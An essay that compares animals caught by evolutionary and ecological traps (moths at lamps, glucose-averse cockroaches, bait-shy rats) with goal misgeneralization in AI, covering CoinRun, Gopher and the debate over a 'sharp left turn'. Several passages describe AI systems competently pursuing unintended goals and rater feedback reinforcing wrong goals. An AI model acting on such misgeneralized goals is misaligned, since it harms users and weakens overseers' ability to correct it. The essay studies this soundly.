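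Some moths can navigate by the stars, which is the kind of ability the story requires. *Bogong moths use a stellar compass for long-distance navigation at night* (2025) describes one such species, and *The impact of artificial light at night on nocturnal insects* (Owens and Lewis, 2018) reports that yellow underwings orient by the north star on moonless nights. But Fabian and colleagues filmed yellow underwings, among other moths, circling a lamp with their backs to it, so an animal with a compass can still crash for another reason.

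On Fabian and colleagues' account, the moth's behavior looks like a capability failure, similar to that of Shah and colleagues' agent with the upside-down view. The moth can't hold a course, so it can't reliably reach food, a mate, or even the lamp. There is also a hint in the field recordings that the insects weren't trying to stay. Orbiting was common in still air, but the insects dispersed when a gust came. If the lamp had been their goal, we might expect them to have flown back.

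You could say that the moth has a goal, keeping its back toward the brightest light, and that it achieves this goal very well. The tilt index supports this description. But if we count every reflex as a goal, many breakdowns would count as successes. The moth also doesn't meet Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization, because its reflex ruins the flying skill it would need to reach food or a mate.

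The lamp can still be an evolutionary trap because it harms insects so much. Owens and Lewis report that 30–40% of insects that approach street lamps die soon afterwards from collisions, overheating, dehydration or predators. Schlaepfer and colleagues' definition doesn't require the animal to keep its abilities, so an evolutionary trap can be a poor analogy for goal misgeneralization.

Some other animals misled by light are better analogies. Newly hatched sea turtles find the ocean by crawling toward the light of the open horizon, and lights on beachfront buildings can lead them inland, even though they still crawl perfectly well. *Skyglow-Induced Luminance Gradients Influence Orientation in a Migratory Moth* (2025) describes something similar in the fall armyworm, a moth that migrates at night. When artificial light brightened part of the sky, the moths consistently turned away from their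 usual seasonal heading and toward the darker part, perhaps, the paper suggests, because darker parts of a natural sky may have given them a clearer view of the stars. If so, the armyworm can still hold a course under artificial light, unlike the moth at the lamp.

The male moth that flies to a pheromone trap falls on the same side of this distinction as the armyworm. He finds the source of the scent and lands on it, and the trap wouldn't work if he couldn't.

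### What ecologists require before they call something a trap

Biologists have had their own trouble with loose examples. Robertson and Hutto (2006), in *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence*, wanted to know how many published cases of ecological traps had good evidence behind them. They required a study to show that

1. the animals prefer one habitat to another, or like both equally,
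2. survival, reproduction or some reasonable stand-in for them differs between the habitats, and
3. the animals do worse in the habitat they prefer, or in one they like just as much as a better one.

They call it a severe trap if the animals prefer the worse habitat and an equal-preference trap if they don't distinguish between the two.

Preference is the hardest part to show. Many researchers had inferred it from which habitat held more animals, which is unreliable because dominant animals may keep the best habitat for themselves and force the rest to crowd into a worse one. Robertson and Hutto recommend looking at which habitat migrating animals settle first, which one dominant animals occupy, or which one individuals return to each year. Researchers can also give animals a choice between the two in an experiment.

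Of the 45 papers they reviewed, only eight had a reasonable measure of preference, and only five met all three requirements. They rated the evidence as strong in three of the five and weak in the other two, which had no replication. Five of the papers that failed put out artificial nests and recorded how often predators raided them. No bird chose those nest sites, so the results could not show what birds prefer. A study of goldeneye ducks measured preference properly but found no detectable harm from the sites the ducks preferred.

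The best-supported cases are mayflies and dragonflies, which find water by the horizontally polarized light its surface reflects. Some asphalt polarizes light so strongly that mayflies prefer a road to a pond or stream, and all the eggs they lay on the road die. Crude oil attracts dragonflies in the same way, even when suitable water is nearby, and those that land on it get stuck and die. The misleading light doesn't stop these insects from flying, choosing a place and landing on it.

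A later review by Hale and Swearer (2016) found more cases. Of the 127 publications it covered, 29 demonstrated a trap by Robertson and Hutto's standard, according to *Ecological traps in bees and butterflies* (Horstmann, 2021). Eight of the 29 were about insects, and seven of those were about aquatic species attracted to artificial or polarized light. The eighth was about a butterfly in restored wetlands in Oregon. The butterfly laid more eggs on host plants in ground that floods each year, where the plants were easier to see, but only about a seventh as many of its eggs survived there as on plants hidden by grass on drier ground.

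In the first review, 11% of papers passed, and in the second, 23% did. The other cases may still have been traps, because many of the studies weren't designed to test for one. Robertson and Hutto thought that traps might be rare, hard to detect, or both. Horstmann thinks there may be few proven cases because traps are hard to prove.

The moth at the lamp probably wouldn't meet the first requirement, which is evidence of preference. There is plenty of evidence of harm, but a moth that passes close to a lamp and loses control hasn't shown that it prefers the lamp. Robertson and Hutto did not accept a study of young seabirds that fly into bright lights and die, because it didn't measure preference either. Their requirements are for habitat choices, so they don't strictly apply to every evolutionary trap, but they make it harder to justify inferring what an animal prefers from where it ends up.

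### A test for AI systems

Researchers who suspect goal misgeneralization face much the same problem, because a low score doesn't show what the system was pursuing. They need to show that the system is still capable in the new situation, and that a specific goal other than the intended one predicts what it does there.

A system's behaviour can itself be evidence of ability, if the system does something difficult that it would be unlikely to do by chance. The evidence is stronger if the system can also achieve the intended goal in the new situation after a little extra training. Without such evidence, the system may simply be broken.

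The other goal has to be specific because we can always invent one afterwards. For example, "it wanted to lose" fits every loss. A useful proposal predicts what the system will do in untried situations, and could turn out to be wrong. Langosco and colleagues' permeable wall in CoinRun was a test of this kind. The ecologists' choice experiments are similar, since giving a mayfly access to both asphalt and water can help distinguish between proposed goals.

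On this test, the lamp is a poor example of a wrong goal. "Reach the lamp" predicts direct flight, which Fabian and colleagues rarely saw. "Keep your back to the light" predicts the moth's flight much better, but the moth can no longer fly where it needs to. The pheromone trap is a better example, because the male can still control his flight and "go to the source of the scent" predicts where he will land.

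Some people doubt that the published AI examples pass either. One reader of Shah and colleagues' work objected that the examples looked like capability failures. The reader argued that an agent will of course fail if its surroundings suddenly change and it has no way to learn from this. In another example, an agent that kept learning almost wiped out the trees by cutting them down too fast, but it eventually did what its designers intended. The reader also found it awkward to say that a language model has goals, and thought that Gopher's needless question was just faulty pattern-matching.

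The objection is right that an ability is missing in these cases. An agent that follows a bad partner can't tell, or doesn't learn, that the partner is bad, just as the male moth can't tell a glue trap from a female. But this doesn't explain why the agent follows the bad partner so skilfully. A system can be unable to correct its goal and still have every ability it needs to pursue that goal. In the original experiment the trees grew back, so the agent had a chance to recover. Shah and colleagues point out that if extinct trees could never return, the agent could never recover, however much it kept learning.

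The objection is stronger against the Gopher example. Gopher would ask what 6 is if it had a goal of always asking at least one question. It would also ask if it had only a crude habit of copying the form of the sample dialogues, so we can't tell which it has from one needless question.

Another reader concluded that systems can stay surprisingly competent while pursuing the wrong goal, but that this isn't what usually happens in strange situations. One of the researchers agreed that this was true of the systems of the time, which were not very general or competent, but did not expect it to stay true as systems became more capable.

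## Are animals stuck with fixed responses while AI systems adapt?

The agent that almost wiped out its trees recovered because it kept learning. A male moth caught on a glue trap gets no second try, and his response to the scent is innate. This contrast may seem to show that animals fall into traps because their responses are fixed, and that AI systems should escape more easily because they learn.

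This question conflates genetic change, which happens in a population over generations, with learning, which changes an individual's behaviour within its life. No animal can alter the genes it inherited, but many learn a great deal. For example, rats that eat a little bait, fall ill and survive may learn to avoid it. AI systems also have slow and fast ways of changing, and the slow way often stops when a company releases the model.

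### What can change in an AI system?

There are at least four ways for an AI system's behaviour to change, and only two of them alter its weights:

| Process in AI | What changes | How long the change lasts | Closest process in animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training before release | The weights | Until someone trains the model again | Selection on genes |
| In-context learning | The input the model is working from | Until that input is gone | Learning within a life |
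| Stored memory | Notes that the system saves and reads later | Until someone deletes the notes | Learning within a life, or teaching if other copies read the notes |
| Retraining after release | The weights | Until the next round of training | Further selection on genes |

The last column is open to dispute. Buckman defends roughly this arrangement in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*. Gradient descent, the usual method of training a neural network, works out whether a small increase in each weight would make the score better or worse, then moves every weight a little in the better direction. Buckman points out that, under a few assumptions, evolution does much the same in the limit, because the expected change in a trait follows the slope of fitness. By contrast, the words in a prompt can give a model a new skill almost at once, as experience can for an animal. Other writers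 match training with what an animal learns during its life, and much of the disagreement about evolution as an analogy comes from this choice.

As of late 2026, a large language model normally keeps the same weights until its developers replace it with a newly trained version. In this respect, a released model is more like a single moth than a population of moths. It can still adapt quickly in other ways, but this does not guarantee that it will pursue the right goal, since Gopher learned to ask its needless question from examples in its input.

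Some narrower systems do get new weights while they are in use. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studied models that predict when machines at the engineering company Bosch will need maintenance. The data covered 25 product configurations over five years, and the models had to learn each new one while older ones stayed in production. Training only on the latest data can cause forgetting, where a model gets worse at what it learned earlier. Storing all the sensor data and retraining on it is often impractical because there is too much of it. Continual learning methods, which train a model in stages while trying to preserve its earlier abilities, reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives. Companies now sell such methods as ordinary products. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) describes a feature from MVTec,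 a maker of industrial vision software, for adapting models to changing production environments.

Some deployed models keep learning, but a new situation alone doesn't make a model learn. Someone has to collect data about the situation and train the model on it.

### Moths in lit cities

Some populations of spindle ermine moths may have adjusted to artificial light. Florian Altermatt and Dieter Ebert collected larvae from 11 populations in Switzerland and France, five in brightly lit urban areas and six in dark rural ones. They raised the larvae under the same conditions and released the adults at one end of a walk-in cage with a light trap at the other. Eight hours later, they counted the moths in the trap. The urban moths' tendency to fly to the light was about 30% weaker than that of the rural moths.

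In *Evolutionary change in flight-to-light response in urban moths*, Van de Schoot, Merckx and colleagues (2024) measured 680 of the moths, which had since spent years in a freezer. The urban males' wings were 3.9% smaller in area than the rural males', and the urban females' wings were 2% narrower than the rural females'. Females with smaller wings were less likely to have flown to the light, and males showed a similar but weaker tendency. This suggests that urban moths respond less to lamps partly because they are less mobile. They may not have become better at telling a lamp from the sky, although the researchers couldn't measure the moths' eyes and don't rule out a change in vision.

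Reduced mobility may also harm the moths, because those that travel less mix less with other populations, which leaves small populations more exposed to chance genetic changes. Lamps may not be the main cause of the reduced mobility. Spindle ermine caterpillars eat only spindle trees, and where these grow in scattered patches, a moth that stays put may do better than one that flies off and finds no trees.

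It's also uncertain how much of the difference is genetic. The larvae had already spent part of their lives in the city or the countryside, and their mothers had lived there too. Tüzün, De Meester and Hölker (2025), in *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks under artificial light at night*, caution that studies of this kind can't rule out effects carried over from those surroundings. A mother's condition can influence her offspring without any difference in their genes. The remedy is to breed the animals in the same conditions for several generations before testing them. The few studies of artificial light that did this found little adaptation:

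- Ground crickets in the second generation showed no sign of it in body size, survival or the dormancy of their eggs.
- Latticed heath moths in the third generation showed none in how light affected their dormancy.
- Spotted wing fruit flies in the fourth generation showed small genetic differences between city and country, and light affected the urban flies less.

The cricket and heath moth studies didn't test flight toward lamps, so they don't contradict the spindle ermine result. But they make it harder to assume that insects everywhere are evolving to avoid harm from artificial light.

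### Cockroaches that find glucose bitter

The evidence from German cockroaches is much stronger. Pest controllers have commonly used poisoned baits against them since the mid-1980s, often adding glucose because cockroaches like sugar. Wada-Katsumata and Schal recount in *Salivary Digestion Extends the Range of Sugar-Aversions in the German Cockroach* (2021) that within a few years of the baits becoming widely used, cockroaches in unrelated populations were avoiding them.

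Selection had changed the cockroaches' response to the cue, glucose; they had not learned to detect the poison. In ordinary cockroaches, glucose stimulates the taste neurons that respond to sugar. In glucose-averse ones, it also stimulates the neurons that respond to bitter substances, and the bitter signals override the sweet ones. Jensen, Wada-Katsumata and colleagues report in *Persistence of a sugar-rejecting cockroach genotype under various dietary regimes* (2017) that a single gene causes the difference. One copy of the altered version is enough to make a cockroach refuse concentrated glucose, even after 48 hours without food.

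That defence works while the bait contains glucose, but it also makes the cockroach reject harmless food. Wada-Katsumata and Schal found that glucose-averse females readily start to eat sugars such as maltose but stop within seconds, because enzymes in their saliva break the maltose down and release glucose, which tastes bitter to them.

Glucose aversion also makes mating harder, because the secretion a male cockroach uses to attract a female contains maltose and related sugars, which put off glucose-averse females. According to Ahmad, Panhalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Mitigating Insecticide Resistance in Urban Pests*, males have since changed the mix of sugars, restoring their success. The aversion also helps protect young cockroaches from poison. They eat adults' droppings, which can contain both glucose and poison from the bait, and glucose-averse young avoid them.

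Jensen and colleagues tested what happens to glucose aversion in cockroaches when there is no poisoned bait. They set up 48 caged populations, each with ten glucose-averse and ten ordinary adults, and gave each cage one of four diets without poison. At the start, half of the copies of the gene in each cage were the ordinary version. If the aversion made no difference to survival or breeding, about a quarter of later cockroaches ($0.5 \times 0.5$) should have had two ordinary copies. To estimate the actual share, the researchers offered males glucose with blue dye in it and checked for blue guts, which showed that they had eaten it.

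After six months, ordinary cockroaches made up more than a quarter of the population only in the cages where all the food contained added glucose. After a year, they did so on all four diets, including plain rodent food with very little glucose. By then the cages held about 2,150 cockroaches on average, and competition for food was fierce. The ordinary strain had lived in laboratories for over 60 years, while the glucose-averse strain came from a different city in 1989, so other inherited differences may have contributed. Still, the result fits the earlier evidence that the aversion has disadvantages.

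A population can therefore lose a defence it no longer needs, which looks a bit like forgetting in a neural network. But the population loses the defence because cockroaches without the aversion outbreed those with it, whereas a network forgets because new training overwrites weights that the old task relied on.

### How fast can a population escape?

Suppose that a trap kills half of the animals that respond to a cue, before they can breed, and that 1% of the population doesn't respond. Suppose also that offspring take after their parents and that the two kinds otherwise do equally well. (These numbers are invented.) There are 99 responders for every non-responder at first, and the trap halves that ratio each generation. After $n$ generations,

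$$\text{share of non-responders} = \frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times (1/2)^n}$$

| Generation | Share that doesn't respond |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 4 | 14% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 7 | 56% |
| 10 | 91% |

Non-responders become the majority in the seventh generation. Even if only one animal in a million had ignored the cue at the start, this would take just 20 generations. A milder trap can last much longer. If it killed only 5% of responders instead of half, non-responders starting at 1% would need about 90 generations to become the majority.

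A population escapes a trap more slowly if the animals that don't respond to it have fewer offspring for some other reason, as cockroaches that refuse sugar might. If they have 20% fewer, non-responders need ten generations to make up half the population. Once the trap disappears, the same disadvantage reduces their share from half to 1% in about 21 generations.

The table also doesn't show how many animals die. If each surviving animal only replaces itself, the population falls below 2% of its original size by the seventh generation. A population of a few hundred might die out before then, which is the danger Schlaepfer and colleagues pointed to. Animals that breed as fast as cockroaches can more easily make up the losses.

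All this assumes that some animals already differ in a heritable way. Jensen and colleagues think the gene for glucose aversion may have been present at low frequency in many cockroach populations before baits existed, perhaps because of older interactions with microbes or plants. Other populations may have less heritable variation. In *Trapped by habitat choice*, Mortier and Bonte (2020) tried to change which plant spider mites prefer. For ten generations, they let mites choose between tomato and cucumber. In some populations they bred only from mites that chose tomato, in others only from mites that chose cucumber, and in the rest they alternated between the two.

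The mites still preferred cucumber, although they had lived on tomato throughout and by the end did better on it than on cucumber. Their preference had become a trap because their ability to live on the plants had evolved without a change in which plant they chose.

### A million identical copies

A standard simplified equation from genetics shows why variation matters so much. If $\bar{z}$ is the average value of a trait, $V$ is the heritable variation in it and $\bar{W}$ is the population's average fitness, then the change in one generation is

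$$\Delta \bar{z} = V \, \frac{d \ln \bar{W}}{d\bar{z}}$$

The fraction on the right is the slope that Buckman compares with gradient descent. When $V$ is zero, the trait does not change, no matter how steep the slope is or how many animals die.

Suppose a company runs a million copies of one model, all with the same weights. If half of them fail and the company shuts those down, the weights of the rest stay the same. Copies may have different inputs and saved notes, but these don't change the weights unless somebody uses them in training. The copies will also tend to make the same mistake in the same situation, whereas a trap that catches most cockroaches may miss a few.

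Gradient descent doesn't need a varied population, because it calculates how changing each weight would affect the score. A single model can therefore learn from its failures if someone records them, scores them and runs the training. Its developer can then replace every copy at once. A cockroach can pass a useful mutation only to its descendants, so correction can be far faster in AI once it begins.

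Customers could also select among companies' models by dropping those that fail. But they would select for what they notice and care about, and a model can do badly at its intended goal while its customers are happy with it.

### Who pays for the mistake?

A cockroach that dies from eating poisoned bait passes on no more genes. The harm itself therefore corrects the population, even if nobody diagnoses the error or knows about it. This process is brutal, and as the arithmetic shows, it is slow when the harm is mild.

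A model can pursue a wrong goal without any consequence to itself. When Langosco and colleagues' agent ran past the coin, it missed the reward, but training was over, so this didn't change its weights. If InstructGPT's advice helps someone rob a grocery store, the store bears the loss. The model's weights are the same the next day, and OpenAI may not hear about the theft.

Correction therefore depends on people noticing the problem and having a reason to act. Bosch easily notices when a machine breaks down, and it has a reason to act because the breakdown costs it money. Correction is much harder when the people who rate a system's output can't see what is wrong with it, because training on their ratings can then strengthen the wrong goal. A cockroach population gets no such misleading feedback from a bait that kills, because a dead cockroach leaves no more offspring, however good the bait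 tasted.

Developers who notice that a model has failed may still not know which goal led to the failure, and then they don't know which cases to add to its training.

### Does evolution shape behaviour, or only the ability to learn it?

Quintin Pope thinks the comparison fails at a more basic level. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) responds to the prediction that AI systems will suddenly become much more generally capable and that the methods that had kept their goals in line will fail at the same time. People who expect this "sharp left turn" often cite human history. Evolution produced humans, who then built a civilization very quickly by evolution's standards and stopped behaving in ways that maximize their fitness.

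Pope replies that evolution doesn't directly shape what people want or do. It shapes genes, which build a brain and give it some innate rewards, and the brain then learns from the world. Even at a conservative two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, while evolution makes one. In most species, Pope says, everything learned this way is lost when the animal dies, but humans pass knowledge on through culture. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives them, culture still advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. Pope argues that this explains the sudden jump in human abilities, and that AI development has no equivalent bottleneck to remove.

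The same point affects the argument about goals. A language model handles new situations with the weights it got from training. Pope argues that modern people are different because their brains learned in the modern world, not on the ancient savannah. That makes ancient and modern humans separate training runs on different data. It isn't surprising that they want different things, and they would even if every learning system did exactly what its training rewarded.

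Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, disputes this in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. Mowshowitz asks why we should be reassured if what people want depends so heavily on the data and conditions of their own learning. Developers keep training more capable systems on new data with new methods, so the systems' goals may depend on those details as well. Mowshowitz also thinks that human history is evidence about AI. If civilization had developed gradually over millions of years and people had consciously tried to maximize their fitness, we would surely have taken this as good news about AI, so the opposite result should be at least slightly bad news.

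Pope's answer uses probabilities. Let $H$ be the sharp turn in human history, and let $G$ be the claim that some general feature of learning systems causes such turns. The usual argument needs $H$ to be likely if $G$ is true and unlikely if it is false. Pope thinks culture would have caused $H$ either way:

$$P(H \mid G) \approx P(H \mid \text{not } G) \approx 1$$

If so, we learn nothing about $G$ from observing $H$. Pope argues that Mowshowitz's alternative history doesn't help, because the way evolution and culture work makes such a world nearly impossible. This seems right, but it depends on Pope's causal account being nearly complete, and critics have found gaps in it. One is that animals do pass on more than genes. Parents teach their young, mothers affect their offspring through hormones, and beavers leave dams behind. Tüzün and colleagues' caution about the moths also concerns non-genetic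 inheritance.

Another reply is that AI systems may be acquiring a second level of learning. Pope wrote that to repeat evolution's mistake, a developer would have to create an inner learning process whose objective doesn't mention human values, give it billions of times as much optimization as the outer process, and let it run without supervision. One reader asked whether models that reason at great length about hard problems already come close to meeting these conditions. They probably don't meet all of them, since developers can train on the results of that reasoning and monitor some of it. But a system that worked for months from its own notes, without any change to its weights, would fit Pope's description better than the language models of 2023 did.

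Pope's objection is much weaker against the insect examples. A male moth doesn't need a lifetime of experience to find female pheromone attractive, and a change in one gene makes glucose taste bitter to a cockroach. In these insects, selection acted on something close to the response itself, and the response was largely unchanged when they encountered glue traps and poisoned bait. This resembles training a network and then releasing it with frozen weights more closely than the example of humans and contraception does.

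## What does it take to poison an animal that learns?

Rats, unlike male moths in glue traps, can survive a mistake and learn from it. One bad meal can put a rat off a food for a year. Yet pest controllers still kill rats in large numbers with poisoned food, so animals that learn can be trapped too. The most successful rat poisons work because the illness comes too late for the rat's learning to save it.

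### How a rat tries a new food

*Food Neophobia in Wild Rats (Rattus norvegicus) Inhabiting a Changeable Environment* (Modlinska and Stryjek, 2016) describes what a rat typically does with an unfamiliar food. It stretches its neck toward the food, touches it with its whiskers and sniffs, then takes a small sample and moves away. If it falls ill within several hours, it avoids that food; otherwise, it eats more the next time. Neophobia therefore limits how much poison a rat eats before it first feels ill.

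Not all rats are this careful. Modlinska and Stryjek studied about 50 wild rats on a farm near Warsaw, where the food changed often and nobody had tried to kill the rats for four years. The researchers coated familiar pellets with new spices such as cardamom and curry. The rats were slower to take these pellets on the first day, but by the third day they were as quick as usual. Neophobia may partly result from people's attempts to exterminate rats, since a population on an island with no human influence for over a century showed none.

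A rat that survives a poisoned sample often refuses the same bait afterwards, which pest controllers call bait shyness. Riley, Manke and Huang (2022), in *Impact of the Aversive Effects of Drugs on Their Use and Abuse*, describe an early experiment by Rzóska in which rats at first accepted a poisoned food but avoided it in later trials. When Rzóska put the same poison into a different food, they readily ate it. Rzóska concluded that the rats had connected the illness with the food and not with the poison. *Calciferols and bait shyness in the laboratory rat* reports a similar result for calciferols, forms of vitamin D that kill rats in large doses. The researchers gave the poison both by tube and in food, and found that the rats were avoiding the food that had carried it, not detecting the poison itself.

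The rats in Rzóska's experiment had learned to avoid a particular food. This protects a rat as well as avoiding the poison would, until somebody puts the poison in a different food. Learning can therefore leave an animal with the same kind of ambiguity that training left in the CoinRun agent.

### What the rat blames

The psychologist John Garcia came across this kind of learning in the early 1950s while studying radiation. His rats avoided water from plastic bottles after drinking from them during exposure, but they still drank from glass bottles, probably because the plastic had given the water a taste. Garcia and his colleagues then gave rats water sweetened with saccharin during exposure. After a single pairing, the rats avoided saccharin for more than 30 days.

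In a later experiment, rats learned to avoid saccharin even when the treatment that made them ill came 75 minutes after the drink. In many other kinds of learning, a delay of more than a few seconds seemed to prevent any learning. *A Tribute to James C. Smith in Celebration of His 90th Birthday* (Spector, 2019) describes a 1967 experiment in which rats learned to avoid sugar water after a delay of six hours. With saccharin, there was a slight effect after 12 hours, though the statistical evidence for it was marginal.

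A rat sees, hears and smells many things over several hours, so it needs some way to pick out the cause of its illness. Garcia and Robert Koelling tested how rats do this by giving them sweetened water from a spout that set off a light and a noise at every lick. They made some rats ill and gave others electric shocks to the feet. The ill rats later avoided the sweet taste much more than the light and noise, while the shocked rats did the opposite. Garcia (1981) describes a second version with food pellets, in which shock made rats avoid pellets of a certain size and illness made them avoid pellets of a certain taste.

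Domjan (2015) points out in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* that these experiments had no control groups. Illness makes rats warier of any new taste for a few hours, so the original rats might have avoided the saccharin without connecting it with their illness. Domjan and Van Miller ruled this out in 1981. They gave every trained rat both illness and shock on different days, but only one of the two followed the cue, and only once. Rats almost completely stopped drinking when a taste had come before illness or a light had come before shock. The other two combinations produced no sign of learning.

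A bias toward blaming tastes makes sense for an animal that can easily eat something bad, but it can also mislead the animal. An animal that learns from one experience can learn a false lesson as quickly as a true one. The rats in Garcia's first experiments learned to avoid saccharin, which was harmless, when radiation had made them ill.

Rats also learn which foods are safe. Kalat and Rozin (1973), in *"Learned Safety" as a Mechanism in Long-Delay Taste-Aversion Learning in Rats*, proposed that aversions are weaker after a longer delay between tasting and illness because a rat gradually learns that a food is safe if nothing happens. The alternative explanation was that the memory of the taste fades. To compare the two, they gave some rats a new drink half an hour before making them ill. Other rats got the drink at that time too, but had also had it three and a half hours earlier. If fading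 memory were the reason, the second group should have learned at least as strong an aversion, because the later drink would have refreshed the memory. It learned a weaker one in all four experiments of this type.

Pest controllers use this by putting out harmless bait for a while before adding poison, so that the rats are eating the bait quickly by the time the poison arrives. Kalat and Rozin didn't study slow poisons, but their results suggest that a delay of a day or more could work in much the same way, by giving the rat time to accept the bait as safe.

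### Poisons that take days

Pest controllers have used anticoagulants against rodents since 1948, according to *Biomarkers Potency to Monitor Non-target Fauna Poisoning by Anticoagulant Rodenticides* (Rached, Moriceau and colleagues, 2020). The liver needs vitamin K to activate four of the proteins that make blood clot, and the body recycles the vitamin. Anticoagulants block an enzyme in this recycling, so the supply of working clotting proteins runs down and the animal bleeds internally. A rat may die two to six days after eating the bait. Rached and colleagues say this delay keeps rodents from connecting the effects with the bait.

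Early field tests suggest this claim is a little too strong. Armour and Barnett, in *The Action of Dicoumarol on Laboratory and Wild Rats*, tried an early anticoagulant, hoping that such a slow poison would not cause bait shyness. But the amount of bait wild rats took each week seemed to fall faster than the number of rats. When the researchers switched the bait from wholemeal to biscuit meal but kept the same poison, the decline slowed or stopped, and at one site the rats ate more for two weeks.

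Armour and Barnett then offered 16 wild rats a choice of plain or sugared flour. Most preferred the sugared flour. The researchers added dicoumarol to it for three or four days, then removed the poison and offered the original choice again. Two rats now clearly preferred plain flour, four more switched to it after a few days, and seven preferred the sugared flour less than before. A long delay therefore makes this learning slower and less reliable but doesn't always prevent it. The bait still reduced the rat populations by about 70% or more within nine weeks in the three main field tests.

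Cholecalciferol, or vitamin D₃, makes rats stop eating within about two days. Klemann, Walther and colleagues (2023), in *The stop-feed effect of cholecalciferol (vitamin D3) and the efficacy of brodifacoum*, gave rats bait with 100 mg of it per kilogram. They ate well for two days, but by the fourth day they were eating almost none. Rats on the same bait without cholecalciferol ate about 75 g a day per kilogram of body weight. At that rate, the dose after two days would be

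$$\text{test bait: } 2 \times 75 \times 0.1 = 15 \text{ mg/kg} \qquad \text{commercial bait: } 2 \times 75 \times 0.75 \approx 112 \text{ mg/kg}$$

The dose that kills half of rats is between 30 and 100 mg/kg. A rat therefore stops eating the weak bait well short of a lethal dose, but it has usually eaten a lethal dose of the commercial bait before it feels the effects. *Efficacy of cholecalciferol rodenticide to control wood rat, Rattus tiomanicus* cites a report in which all 145 Norway rats that ate bait of commercial strength died, after about four days on average.

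Klemann and colleagues also tested whether the weak dose would make rats eat less of a much stronger poison, the anticoagulant brodifacoum. They treated two farms with brodifacoum alone and two with both compounds. In total, the rats ate bait equal to 4.8 and 6.6 times a normal day's food on the farms treated with brodifacoum alone, but only 2.7 and 2.9 times on the farms treated with both. All four farms lost more than 90% of their rats. The rats that felt ill ate about half as much bait, but this made almost no difference to how many survived, because they had already eaten a lethal dose of brodifacoum.

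Rats can also survive an anticoagulant without learning anything. Researchers described the first resistant population in the 1960s. Changing a single amino acid in the enzyme that these poisons block can cause strong resistance. Chemists responded with a second generation of anticoagulants, which Rached and colleagues say are more than ten times as effective as the first against resistant rodents. Some rats and mice now resist several of these too. On the farms that Klemann and colleagues treated, 79% of the 183 dead rats they tested carried a gene for resistance, but brodifacoum was strong enough to kill them anyway.

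Unlike the cockroaches, which inherit a dislike of glucose, a resistant rat still eats the bait, but its blood keeps clotting. A delay of several days can prevent a rat from learning what made it ill, but natural selection still favours rats that survive the poison.

### A fast poison and a slow one

A simple model shows how delay, caution and the strength of the poison work together. Suppose that a rat eats 1 g of a new bait on the first night, 3 g on the second and 10 g on every night after that, always in one short meal. Let $E$ be the amount it has eaten when it falls ill, $D$ the amount that kills it, and $a$ the chance that it connects the illness with the bait. If it doesn't make the connection, it keeps eating and dies. Then

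$$\text{chance of escape} = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } E < D \\ 0 & \text{if } E \geq D \end{cases}$$

The numbers below are invented.

| Poison | When illness begins | Eaten by then ($E$) | Lethal amount ($D$) | Chance of making the connection ($a$) | Chance of escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | An hour after the first meal | 1 g | 5 g | 90% | 90% |
| Slow | A few hours after the third meal | 14 g | 5 g | 20% | 0% |
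| Slow but weak | A few hours after the third meal | 14 g | 40 g | 20% | 20% |
| Fast but very strong | An hour after the first meal | 1 g | 0.5 g | 90% | 0% |
| Fast, after a week of harmless bait | An hour after the first poisoned meal | 10 g | 5 g | 60% | 0% |

With the slow poison, the rat would die even if it were certain to make the connection, because by then it would have eaten nearly three times the lethal amount. If it ate only 1 g a night, it would have eaten 3 g when it fell ill and would have a 20% chance of escape. But a rat that cautious would also get very little from the harmless foods it found. Real poisons don't have such a sharp lethal limit, and the body can clear some of the poison between meals, so the model exaggerates how suddenly the rat's chances disappear.

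### When can learning free an animal from a trap?

*Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* (Greggor et al., 2019) divides learning into four steps. The animal has to perceive a cue, respond to it, experience the outcome and then change its behaviour. A trap can interfere with any of these steps.

An animal encounters some traps only once, because the first mistake kills it or because it makes the choice only once in its life. For example, an insect that lays all its eggs on the wrong plant may never lay again. The animal can't learn to avoid these traps from its own experience, though it may be able to learn from others.

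In other traps, the animal survives but doesn't get the information it needs. A frog may lay her eggs in a pond that dries up after she has left, so she never finds out that her tadpoles died. An animal that catches a disease from another may not be able to tell where it came from. If a food has always varied in quality, a few bad meals may look like bad luck. With an approaching train, by contrast, the outcome follows the warning too quickly for the animal to respond.

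The northern quoll, an Australian marsupial that eats poisonous cane toads, can learn to avoid them. A large toad can kill a quoll, but a small one may only make it ill. A quoll that survives a small toad then avoids large ones as well.

Even good information can mislead an animal if conditions change again. Kloskowski (2021), in *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive*, studied red-necked grebes, a water bird, on fish ponds in Poland. Ponds with large carp attract grebes in spring but have too little food that their chicks can swallow. Grebes that had nested on such ponds moved elsewhere the next year in 33 of 40 cases, and in 25 of those 33 they chose a pond that had been good the year before. That rule is sensible in a natural lake, but fish farmers often moved the fish between years, so many of the previously good ponds were now bad, and some of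 the grebes that had moved fell into the same trap again.

Learning can also lead an animal into a trap. Gannets learn to follow fishing boats and eat the fish that crews discard. This food is easy to get but too poor for their chicks, and the adults have little reason to stop because they find it rewarding. Kelliher and Munger (2015), in *Chemostimuli for guanylyl cyclase-D-expressing olfactory sensory neurons promote the acquisition of preferences*, created a similar problem for mice. Mice learn to like foods that other mice have eaten, partly through chemicals in urine and droppings. The researchers let mice smell cocoa or cinnamon together with one of these chemicals, then offered them two foods, both containing the anticoagulant warfarin. About 76% of what the mice ate had the smell they had learned to like.

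Four days later, the figure was still 74%, although by then the mice were eating much less overall. On the second day of another test, mice could choose between food with the familiar smell that contained warfarin and ginger-flavoured food that didn't. Again, 74% of what they ate was the poisoned food. Their learning worked normally, but it made the poison more attractive.

### Feedback for an AI system

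An AI system's ability to adapt, like a rat's, helps only if the system gets feedback in time, can tell what caused it, and makes its first mistakes where the damage is limited. The same language model can therefore learn much more from some tasks than from others. When it writes and runs a program, it may see an error message a second later that points to a particular line, and it can undo its change. When it gives someone medical advice, the result may appear weeks later, have several possible causes, and never reach the model.

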